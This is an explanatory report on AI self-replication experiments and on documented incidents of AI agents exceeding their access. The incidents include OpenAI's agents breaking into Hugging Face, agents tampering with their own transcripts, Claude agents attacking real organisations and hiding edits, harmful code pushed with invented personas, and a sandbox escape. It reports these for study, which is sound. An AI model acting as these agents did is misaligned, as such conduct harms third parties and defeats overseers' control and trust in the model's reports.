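To test chain replication, Air and colleagues saved machines on which an agent had left a working copy, then gave the copy the same task against a new target with a different flaw. When refusals are excluded, the larger Qwen3.5 model succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At those rates, an agent with one attempt at each step would complete all three about once in 900 tries.

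Many replicas also refused to continue. The model refused in 327 of 421 runs at the third step, but in none of the 114 runs at the second. This inconsistency makes it hard to predict whether refusals would interrupt a real chain of replicas.

The researchers then ran a more realistic test, without containers, on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one prompt to an agent on the first machine that ran on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model. The agent broke into the second machine, installed its own weights and scaffold there, and passed on the prompt. The replica did the same to the third machine, and the next replica to the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

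This is the clearest published example of self-replication across separate computers. However, one chain is not enough to establish how often such an attempt would succeed, and the researchers had arranged the machines so that the same prompt led each replica to its next target.

Air and colleagues list several other ways in which their tests were easier than the real world. Each target had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as software that detects intruders. The targets also held credentials in places where real websites rarely keep them. Every target needed suitable graphics processors and enough storage, which few computers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the biggest obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable, which they did not test. But they also did not train any model for the task or tune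 the scaffolds to particular open models, so a determined operator might succeed more often on the same targets.

### Household devices

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) cites a June 2026 study in which AI agents acted like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another without human help. The paper itself, which Anthropic published on 12 October 2026, is about whether something similar could happen on cheap household devices instead of data-centre servers.

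One experiment tested only whether such devices can run a useful model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reported that the researchers bought 15 television boxes for about $55 each and divided a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 among them, because no single box had enough memory. The model worked, but slowly. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, gives its speed as 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a 300-word reply would take about 17 minutes. People set up the boxes, so no agent copied itself.

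Another experiment tested whether a small model could install a model on unfamiliar hardware. Zhou and Freeman report that a model with 9 billion parameters got one running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese report on the experiments, the small model was Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and it installed an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The experiment tested only one component of replication, but it matters because conventional malware usually fails on a device that its author did not plan for, whereas an agent can read the error messages and try something else.

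In the same research, small models did better when each agent left notes for the next. Their success rate at installing a model rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, 量子位 reported. Their weights did not change. Tests that start every agent from scratch may therefore understate what a long line of replicas could do. Letting the small model consult a much stronger one made no difference, apparently because the small model could not come up with useful questions.

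### The GLM-5.2 runs

The experiment that attracted the most attention used GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Nolan, the researchers built an isolated network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices and put an AI worm on one of them. Its task was to find the other machines, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five runs, and 量子位 reports that it reached seven in the other. No other open model in the test completed the whole process. The smaller ones could do individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

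These runs were much simpler than a real attack. The machines required no login, so the agent had no access control to get past. Saxton notes that the researchers call their results an upper bound for this reason, and that they wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Five runs are also too few to give a precise success rate.

It is also doubtful whether GLM-5.2 replicated at all. 量子位 reported that the worm installed the small Llama 3.1 on each machine. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) say that the model controlling the worm ran elsewhere. If so, the scaffold spread from machine to machine but GLM-5.2 did not, and whoever was running GLM-5.2 could have stopped the spread by switching the model off. The copies would not meet the Fudan researchers' standard for a replica either.

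Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, made several of these criticisms publicly. Nolan quotes him as saying "the experiment was engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents were instructed to spread, and that the target machines were open to anyone.

The objection that the agent was following orders has little force against a test of capability, since a criminal would give the same orders. The missing login is a more serious problem. Some household devices are poorly secured, so an open machine is plausible, but the experiment provides no evidence about how many real devices an agent could get into. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considered the threat less novel than it seems. That is a reasonable view of the copying itself, because five months earlier Palisade's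 agents had already broken into machines and installed their own weights on them, but the use of cheap hardware is new.

### The projection for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman estimate that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They add that small models able to spread their own weights "may be possible soon after". As of early December 2026, the projected date was weeks away.

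A sudden improvement of this kind is plausible. Small models can already do many of the steps, and a moderate gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of completing them all. An agent that succeeds at each of seven steps 80% of the time completes all seven in 21% of runs. At 95% per step, it completes all seven in 70% of runs. Claude's rise from 6% to 81% in Palisade's tests followed much the same pattern, as the first steps were already easy and performance on the later ones improved quickly.

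Even if the projection is right, it is narrower than some of the headlines, because it concerns a simplified test in which no machine required a login. A small model that passed the test on ordinary computers would run at a tiny fraction of its speed there if it had only a group of television boxes. No agent in the experiments described here got past an access control and then ran its own weights on household devices.

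In every experiment, the researchers gave the agent its task. The table below shows what else they provided in each one and what they left to the agent.

| Experiment | What the researchers provided | What the agent had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | The agent's own files and full use of a machine able to run two agents | Work out how to start a second copy | Working copies on the same machine in 5 of 10 trials (Llama 3.1) and 9 of 10 (Qwen2.5) |
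| Pan and colleagues, March 2025 | Access to a prepared target with basic software | Move its files, install missing software and start the copy | 11 of 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials |
| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | The address of a target with one simple flaw, a credential to find and suitable hardware | Break in, then install and start the copy | 0% to 33% for models copying their own weights, and 0% to 81% for closed models installing Qwen, leaving out refusals |
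| Zhou and Freeman, hardware test, October 2026 | Nine types of hardware and a different model to install | Get the model running | Success on 8 of the 9 types |
| Zhou and Freeman, GLM-5.2 runs, October 2026 | Eight simulated devices with no login and a smaller model to install | Find the machines, spread to them and start the smaller model | All eight machines in 4 of 5 runs |

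## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. About 700 agents joined the attack, and OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. No published account reports that any agent copied model weights, so the case is evidence about getting past access controls, not self-replication.

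Most of the public information about the incident comes from the two companies and one outside investigation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) appeared the same day and reports what the three found during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

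### The test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test to find out the most its models could do.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for several days. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

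OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in its own sandbox, with no direct connection to the internet. But the agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it through a shared internal service that was connected to the internet. Until early July, many sandboxes used the same credential for this service.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw that the agent was supposed to use could not lead to the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the target programs, according to Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI found only 198 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever answered correctly. Both figures can be right because an agent can sometimes get the correct flag in a way that the task forbids. Those 198 tasks account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

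### Timeline

The agents began getting around their restrictions during training, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note on the shared service asking other agents for a missing file. |
| 26 May | Agents use the service to reach the internet. Around this time, a team at OpenAI sees some of this activity. |
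| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator control of the service. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the test, and they let it continue. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents knocks out the service. OpenAI discovers that they had taken control of it, rebuilds it and resumes testing. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shares them. |
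| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems. Hugging Face shuts them out on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. |
| 19 July | Agents take control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and stop the test. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits responsibility. |

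### The message board and the attack

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents divided up the work, and some coordinated the others. Some gave up their chance of completing a task to try something risky and report what happened. The investigators think the group did things that no single agent of similar ability could have done, even with much more time. Tests of one agent at a time, like most of those in earlier sections, would miss this.

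The agents did not need to attack anyone to pass. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version did not check how flags were obtained. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

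OpenAI describes the attack mainly as a search for solutions to the tasks, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that most agents were more interested in finding out how the scorer worked. They had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled the main motive as understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 agents, and as finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

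Many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period joined in. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

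On 11 July, the agents ran their first commands on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access in several parts of the company's systems. According to OpenAI, they eventually ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of them on a single day. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write that timeline, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

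Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. SANS's *SEC536*, a page for a course on securing AI systems, says that the company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure and reported that nobody took any user data. That claim appears to conflict with OpenAI's report, which says that agents downloaded a private file from a user's account. The file contained material for another hacking test, so Hugging Face may have meant that the agents took no personal information.

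The agents gained access in three ways. When they first left notes for one another in May, they used a credential that OpenAI had given them on a service that allowed it, so they did not have to bypass any controls. They got into Hugging Face accounts with credentials that other people had accidentally made public. They also exploited previously unknown software flaws at both companies. Closing one route was therefore not enough. In early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential and blocked the flaw it knew about, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day of testing resuming.

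It is not clear how much further the attack would have gone. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all 11 of the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that something outside the agents' control ended these runs, but don't know what. Activity had already fallen a good deal by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

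### Tampering with the record

The agents also worked on ways to falsify the transcripts of their own actions, so that a flag they had obtained by cheating would look legitimate. The investigators found altered entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. In one test, an agent's transcript shows a command that should have printed a particular word, but a hidden program had replaced that word with a different one.

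All the alterations the investigators found were small experiments, and the steps the agents took to set them up were still visible. More careful tampering would have been harder to spot. The agents' reasoning suggests they were trying to fool the automated scorer, and there is very little sign that they were trying to deceive people.

OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers or monitors see. Yet Wijk and colleagues found the false entries in transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI's monitors may use a different record, but its report doesn't say so. The discrepancy matters because anyone trying to work out which agent did what would start with these transcripts.

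### The agents inside OpenAI's own systems

While Hugging Face was dealing with the break-in, agents also gained access to OpenAI's research computers. On 13 July, they stole a key that let them create their own administrator credentials for the shared service. Six days later, agents in a separate test, running on a different internal model, found the key where the earlier agents had left it and used it to regain control.

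OpenAI reports that on 19 July agents took full control of a group of research computers and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The agents also changed network settings, which may have exposed part of the company's internal systems to the internet. Responders later deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The company says none of this affected customer data or its products.

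The first alert that day came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. The agents gained much of this access between those times.

### Why Hugging Face noticed first

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were exchanging messages through the shared service. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. When the service failed a week later, the people in charge of the response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. They treated the problem as a security flaw, fixed it, and let the tests resume.

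OpenAI now accepts that it should have acted sooner on some of these signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* both put the missed warnings in their headlines. OpenAI probably failed to act partly because staff expect hacking during a hacking test, so an alert traced to one looks like a false alarm.

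OpenAI already used automated monitors to check the written reasoning of many of its models, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI revised its monitoring after studying this incident, so the new version should be expected to catch it.

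The company makes a similar claim about the safeguards in its products. In experiments after the incident, agents taking ExploitGym were over 100 times less likely to attack other systems when they had ChatGPT's instructions and scaffold. If that result holds up, the July attack is weak evidence of how often OpenAI's customers would see such behaviour. But these safeguards can't prevent attacks during tests that a developer runs without them.

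Hugging Face, by contrast, was looking for intruders. It used AI to sort through security data from its servers, and several signals together revealed the attack. It then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the records were full of attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it ran on its own computers.

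Even so, Hugging Face could not tell who was behind the attack, and disclosed only that the intruder was an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. The agents had worked partly through other people's accounts and a rented computer belonging to neither company, which made the activity harder to trace.

Hugging Face learned from OpenAI, almost by accident, who was behind the break-in. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the break-in, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). An operator that had kept less evidence, or had chosen not to get in touch, might have left the victim guessing for much longer.

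### Did any agent copy its weights?

Neither company reports that an agent copied any model's weights, nor do Wijk and colleagues, but none of them explicitly rules it out. The agents acted on Hugging Face's computers over the network while their models kept running on OpenAI's.

The agents left a small program on Hugging Face's servers that fetched instructions and sent back the results. The program had no model of its own, so it was not a replica, though Hugging Face described the attackers' control system as "self-migrating", which could be mistaken for self-replication.

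OpenAI could therefore end the incident by stopping its own models. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and stopped one more version.

Stopping an agent also did not stop others from using what it had passed on. The agent that started the main message board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more time left. On 19 July, agents reused a stolen key that other agents had obtained in a test that had already ended. An operator in this position has to cancel credentials and remove shared notes as well as switch off the agents.

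The agents did not copy themselves, but this is only weak evidence that OpenAI's weights were secure. They were trying to pass a test, and a copy on another machine would not obviously have helped. OpenAI does not say in its report whether the access the agents gained on 19 July could have led them to any weights, though it has since tightened access to its weights.

### How independent was the investigation?

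OpenAI agreed to let Wijk and colleagues answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data they received was from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) drew attention to this narrow period. The period excludes the first message boards in May and the takeover of OpenAI's research computers on 19 July. The investigators' remit also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked, so the public account of who missed which warning comes from OpenAI.

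OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited how much of the agents' original reasoning they could quote. The investigators say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

They needed that access because there was too much material for people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and tended to accept the attackers' own view of what they were doing. The investigators found no case of the model lying to them, but are not confident that they would have noticed. The broad outline of the attack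 is fairly reliable, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both describe it from their own records. Findings about motives and about how rarely agents tried to deceive people depend much more on the AI analysis.

The investigators also disclose that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They write that these concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

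*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, complained that OpenAI's own report contains almost none of the agents' reasoning and concluded, "That's not the full report we need."

Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement, arguing that bringing in outside researchers early is very valuable, and praise OpenAI's staff for answering questions and supplying more data on request. The history of their report supports them, because they discovered the successful tampering only on their third visit, after OpenAI had given them a nearly complete set of transcripts. The transcripts they had on the first two visits covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. They had planned one visit, and could return only because OpenAI invited them back.

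## What other cases are on record of agents exceeding their access?

Companies and test organisations have disclosed several other cases of agents exceeding the access their operators intended. Agents broke into real companies, tried to get harmful code into a public software project, used credentials nobody had given them, and sent the police a false tip about a murder. In the most damaging cases, somebody had connected the agents' test environment to the internet by mistake, so the agents did not have to break out of it. Nobody has reported that any of these agents copied its own weights.

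### Internet access left open by mistake

After OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, agents broke into the systems of three real organisations.

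The company Irregular had built the tests. Each one gave the agent an invented scenario and told it to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the agent that everything was simulated and that there was no internet access, but did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online. Anthropic had also switched off the filters its products use to block hacking, though the models still had their safety training.

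In one of these tests, the invented company had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. They took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. The agent eventually recognised that the system was real in all four runs, but never stopped for that reason.

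An agent running on Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site from which programmers install code. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 outside computers. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new software in isolation to check it. One company exposed its credentials while doing so, and the agent used them to get into that company's database. Earlier in the run, the agent had tried and failed to get money.

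The third incident involved an internal research model. When its agent could not reach the intended target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the company was real.

A second report, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026), discloses a fourth incident, which the first search missed because it overlooked a batch of transcripts. In January 2026, an agent running on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic found this only in August, while preparing material for METR.

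The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The September report also states that the Opus 4.7 agents deleted records at the company they attacked, which the July report had not mentioned. It revises Anthropic's July view that the agents had simply mistaken real systems for part of the exercise.

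These incidents show that agents can break into real companies, though Anthropic says the techniques were basic. They are little evidence of whether Claude can escape from a sandbox, since the agents did not need to. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) argues that the problem lies in the supply chain for tests, because one partner built all four. That explains how the agents got online, but not why an agent would continue an attack after recognising that the target was real.

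### Internet access given on purpose

In its July 2026 test, AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download what they needed. To compare two simulated networks, it ran seven models on them a total of 122 times, with the developers' hacking filters off. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

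In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes to the project. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent messages and files to other people to persuade them to run harmful programs. One member of the public opened some of the code, but suspected it was harmful and used an isolated environment.

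AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 separate decisions to break the rules. One agent left public messages inviting others to work with it, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up.

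No agent escaped its sandbox or tried to. The sandbox kept the agents separate from AISI's other systems throughout, as intended. The agents did get around some restrictions on GitHub, the website that hosts the project. They reached GitHub through a connection AISI had given them, but they did not have permission to use it against outsiders.

### Barriers that agents got past

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview escaped from a sandbox, a secured computer, after a simulated user told it to try to get out and message the researcher running the test. The computer could connect to only a few chosen services, but the agent found a way to reach the wider internet and emailed the researcher. Anthropic describes the case in its April 2026 system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks.

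The agent then posted details of its method, without being asked, on several websites that were hard to find but open to the public. Only the posting is evidence of what the model does without being told. The escape is evidence of its capability, and treating the two as one act wrongly suggests that the model had decided to leave.

The model's weights were on a separate, better-protected system. The agent did not show that it could reach them or any of Anthropic's internal services, so Anthropic does not consider the case a full escape from containment.

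Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a check of recent internal tests of unreleased models. In tests that used Anthropic's own sandbox software, the company found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox boundary to reach outside resources. It did find that models had taken advantage of several configuration mistakes, though none of these led to a break-in elsewhere.

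At the end of 2025, researchers at Alibaba described a different kind of overstepping in the technical report on their ROME model. While they were training ROME to act as an agent, it used some of the computing power to mine cryptocurrency, which none of its tasks called for. The cloud provider's firewall flagged unusual traffic from the training servers, and the researchers at first suspected an ordinary security problem. They traced it to the agent by matching the times of the alerts with records of the agent's actions.

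The ROME case matters for autonomous replication and adaptation because an agent needs money or computing power to keep copies of itself running. However, mining only turns computing power the agent already has into money, and the report does not describe the agent spending the proceeds.

In September 2026, Irregular reported that an agent had changed its own underlying model. This is a problem for accountability even if nothing leaves the operator's systems. An operator who approved an agent based on one model's test results could end up running a model nobody had approved for the job.

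### Credentials in everyday work

Mythos Preview also exceeded its access while Anthropic's staff were using it for real work. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), staff used the model widely for research, training and security, often with only occasional human involvement. It had no permission to manage access controls.

Early versions nevertheless searched for credentials on the computers they were working on. In several cases they obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including those for messaging services and for the system that stores source code. They also edited files they had no permission to edit. Occasionally they did these things after a warning from the scaffold not to work around an obstacle.

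In a few rare cases, the agent tried to hide what it had done. One early version found a way to edit files that were off limits, then kept its changes out of the file history. Other incidents were more like carelessness. For example, one agent published internal technical material against the user's wishes, and another was asked by a researcher to stop one test on a server but stopped every similar test as well.

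Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions. It says it did not know how much risk those versions posed when it first let staff use them. The final version still took reckless shortcuts in lower-stakes work, but Anthropic had not seen the same severe misbehaviour from it.

Of the companies' disclosures, this evidence comes about as close as any to ordinary commercial use, but it is only moderately good. The developer had access to its own records and reported things that embarrassed it. However, it published summaries rather than full transcripts and did not say how many of the incidents involved credentials.

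There is less evidence from customers' use of agents. *OpenAI flags new incidents of 'concerning' behavior* (Chan, 2026) describes six cases that OpenAI disclosed in September, all of which the company had found during training or testing. In one, an agent needed an online source to cite for its answer, so it uploaded a file to the public internet without asking the user. The agent was not authorised to do this, but it did not use anyone else's credential.

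Customer cases may be happening despite the lack of well-documented examples. A firm may never notice that its agent has found a password and logged in with it, or may notice but prefer to change the password and say nothing.

### Websites that anyone can use

Agents can also cause trouble without bypassing any access control. On 18 July 2026, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the agent's task was to think up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The website's records show that the tip was marked as spam, and it never reached the police.

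The form was open to everyone, so there was no access control to bypass. Anthropic disclosed the general problem on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds. Agents submitted sensitive forms when they should not have, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

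Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less serious than the break-ins. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement, because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have.

The October cases still matter because the agents were not supposed to be hacking. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, the cases described in detail arose in tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. Many businesses want agents for this kind of work. The summary adds that Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring were adequate.

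### Who noticed, and how long it took

Most of the affected organisations did not notice. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had detected the break-in. The earliest of those incidents dated from April, so some had gone unnoticed for up to about 16 weeks. The January incident took at least six months to come to light.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It already had the transcripts, but for most tests its automatic checks had covered only a sample of them.

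The site that hosted Mythos 5's harmful software did better, because its own security systems removed the software within about an hour. That limited the spread, but nobody learned from the removal that an AI agent was responsible for the software or had gone on to use a company's credentials.

AISI detected the problem faster than Anthropic did because an alarm went off while the tests were still running. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff shut down all the runs within an hour. Real-time monitoring of the test itself might have caught the agents sooner, and AISI said in its incident report that it was introducing such monitoring.

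The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only because Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the agent sent it. Otherwise, it might not have been connected with an AI agent, since spam filters routinely handle false submissions.

These delays affect what the public record shows. The Next Web observes that almost no other developer could search transcripts on the scale Anthropic did, and that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. Companies that search harder will therefore have more incidents to report, and a company that reports none may not have looked.

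### How test settings differ from products

Nearly all these agents ran in conditions that ordinary customers don't get. In hacking tests, evaluators run agents without the filters that developers put in their products, give the agents a target to attack, and reward them for finding unusual ways around obstacles. Anthropic considers these tests unusually likely to produce such incidents because of these conditions and because evaluators run the tests many thousands of times.

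Anthropic checked whether the safeguards in its products would have stopped the July incidents. The hacking filters of Claude Fable 5, which is on general sale, would have blocked all three, according to Anthropic's September report. A separate filter for agents that work without step-by-step approval would have blocked two. A new monitoring system, which reads an agent's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the agent's reasoning would have led the system to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

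This is encouraging, but Anthropic tested its safeguards on incidents it had already studied. Some approved partners use Mythos 5 without the hacking filters, and Anthropic was still drawing up rules for those partners at the end of August.

Filters against hacking are also unlikely to help when an agent does something that would be harmless in another context. Submitting a form is normal for an agent, for example, but whether it is acceptable depends on what the form contains and who receives it. Switching filters back on would therefore prevent only some of the incidents in this record. Most of these incidents happened in tests, but the internal use of Mythos Preview is another exception because it involved employees doing real work.

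### How to read the rates

In AISI's results, models acted without permission in 10 of 122 runs (8%), but the rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models did not do so in any of their 44 combined runs.

The 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 would be about 10% to 36% if the runs were independent, but the true uncertainty is greater because later agents used what earlier ones had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it had no permitted way to complete the task. The 21% is therefore the rate for one difficult and partly faulty test, with the internet open and the filters off.

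Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which an agent could have reached the internet and found break-ins at real organisations in six, or about one in 23,500. AISI's overall rate is nearly 2,000 times as high, but the two rates measure different things. Most of the agents in Anthropic's runs probably had a solvable task and no reason to look elsewhere. The rate among agents that were online and stuck could be much higher, but Anthropic has not published the number of such runs.

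Dividing the seven known runs by 481 million transcripts would be even less informative, because that total includes training runs and sub-agent logs, many of which never had internet access.

A rate measured with safeguards off is best read as an estimate of how often a model will try something under those conditions. Estimating how often it would succeed in a product also requires knowing at least how often customers create similar conditions and how often the safeguards fail. If an agent attempts an unauthorised attack in 8% of hacking tasks and a filter stops 99% of attempts, about one hacking task in 1,250 would end in an attack that gets past the filter. The rate in ordinary use would be far lower, because few customers set agents hacking tasks.

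Anthropic monitored work with its coding agent and found that fewer than one in a million transcripts contained clear cases of early Mythos Preview versions hiding what they had done. At exactly one in a million, a service handling ten million sessions a day would still produce ten cases daily. The measured rate covers only concealment that the monitoring caught, so it can't be used as the rate at which agents exceed their access.

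Developers could provide a better figure by publishing the number of violations alongside the number of sessions in which agents had the opportunity to commit one. In a letter dated 2 September, the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not answered his question about how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year.

The table lists the main cases for which there are published details.

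| Case | Test or deployment | Barrier defeated or left open | Harm | Who noticed, and how long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Training | Agent misused computing power it had for training | Computing power diverted to mining | Cloud provider's firewall raised the alarm, and researchers later traced it to the agent |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Test | Internet left open by mistake | Break-in at outside organisations | Anthropic, after at least six months |
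| Claude Opus 4.7 | Test | Internet left open by mistake | Credentials and user data taken, records deleted | Anthropic, after up to about 16 weeks |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Test | Internet left open by mistake | Harmful software ran on 15 computers, and the agent entered one company's database | Software site removed it within about an hour; Anthropic found the cause on 24 July |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Test | Internet left open by mistake | Break-in at one company | Anthropic, after up to about 16 weeks |
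| Early Claude Mythos Preview, sandbox escape | Test | Agent got past a restricted connection, as instructed | Details of the method posted publicly | The agent told the researcher, as instructed |
| Early Claude Mythos Preview, staff use | Internal deployment | Agent used credentials it had found and got past file permissions | Internal material leaked and other people's tests stopped, in separate incidents | Anthropic, partly through automated monitoring |
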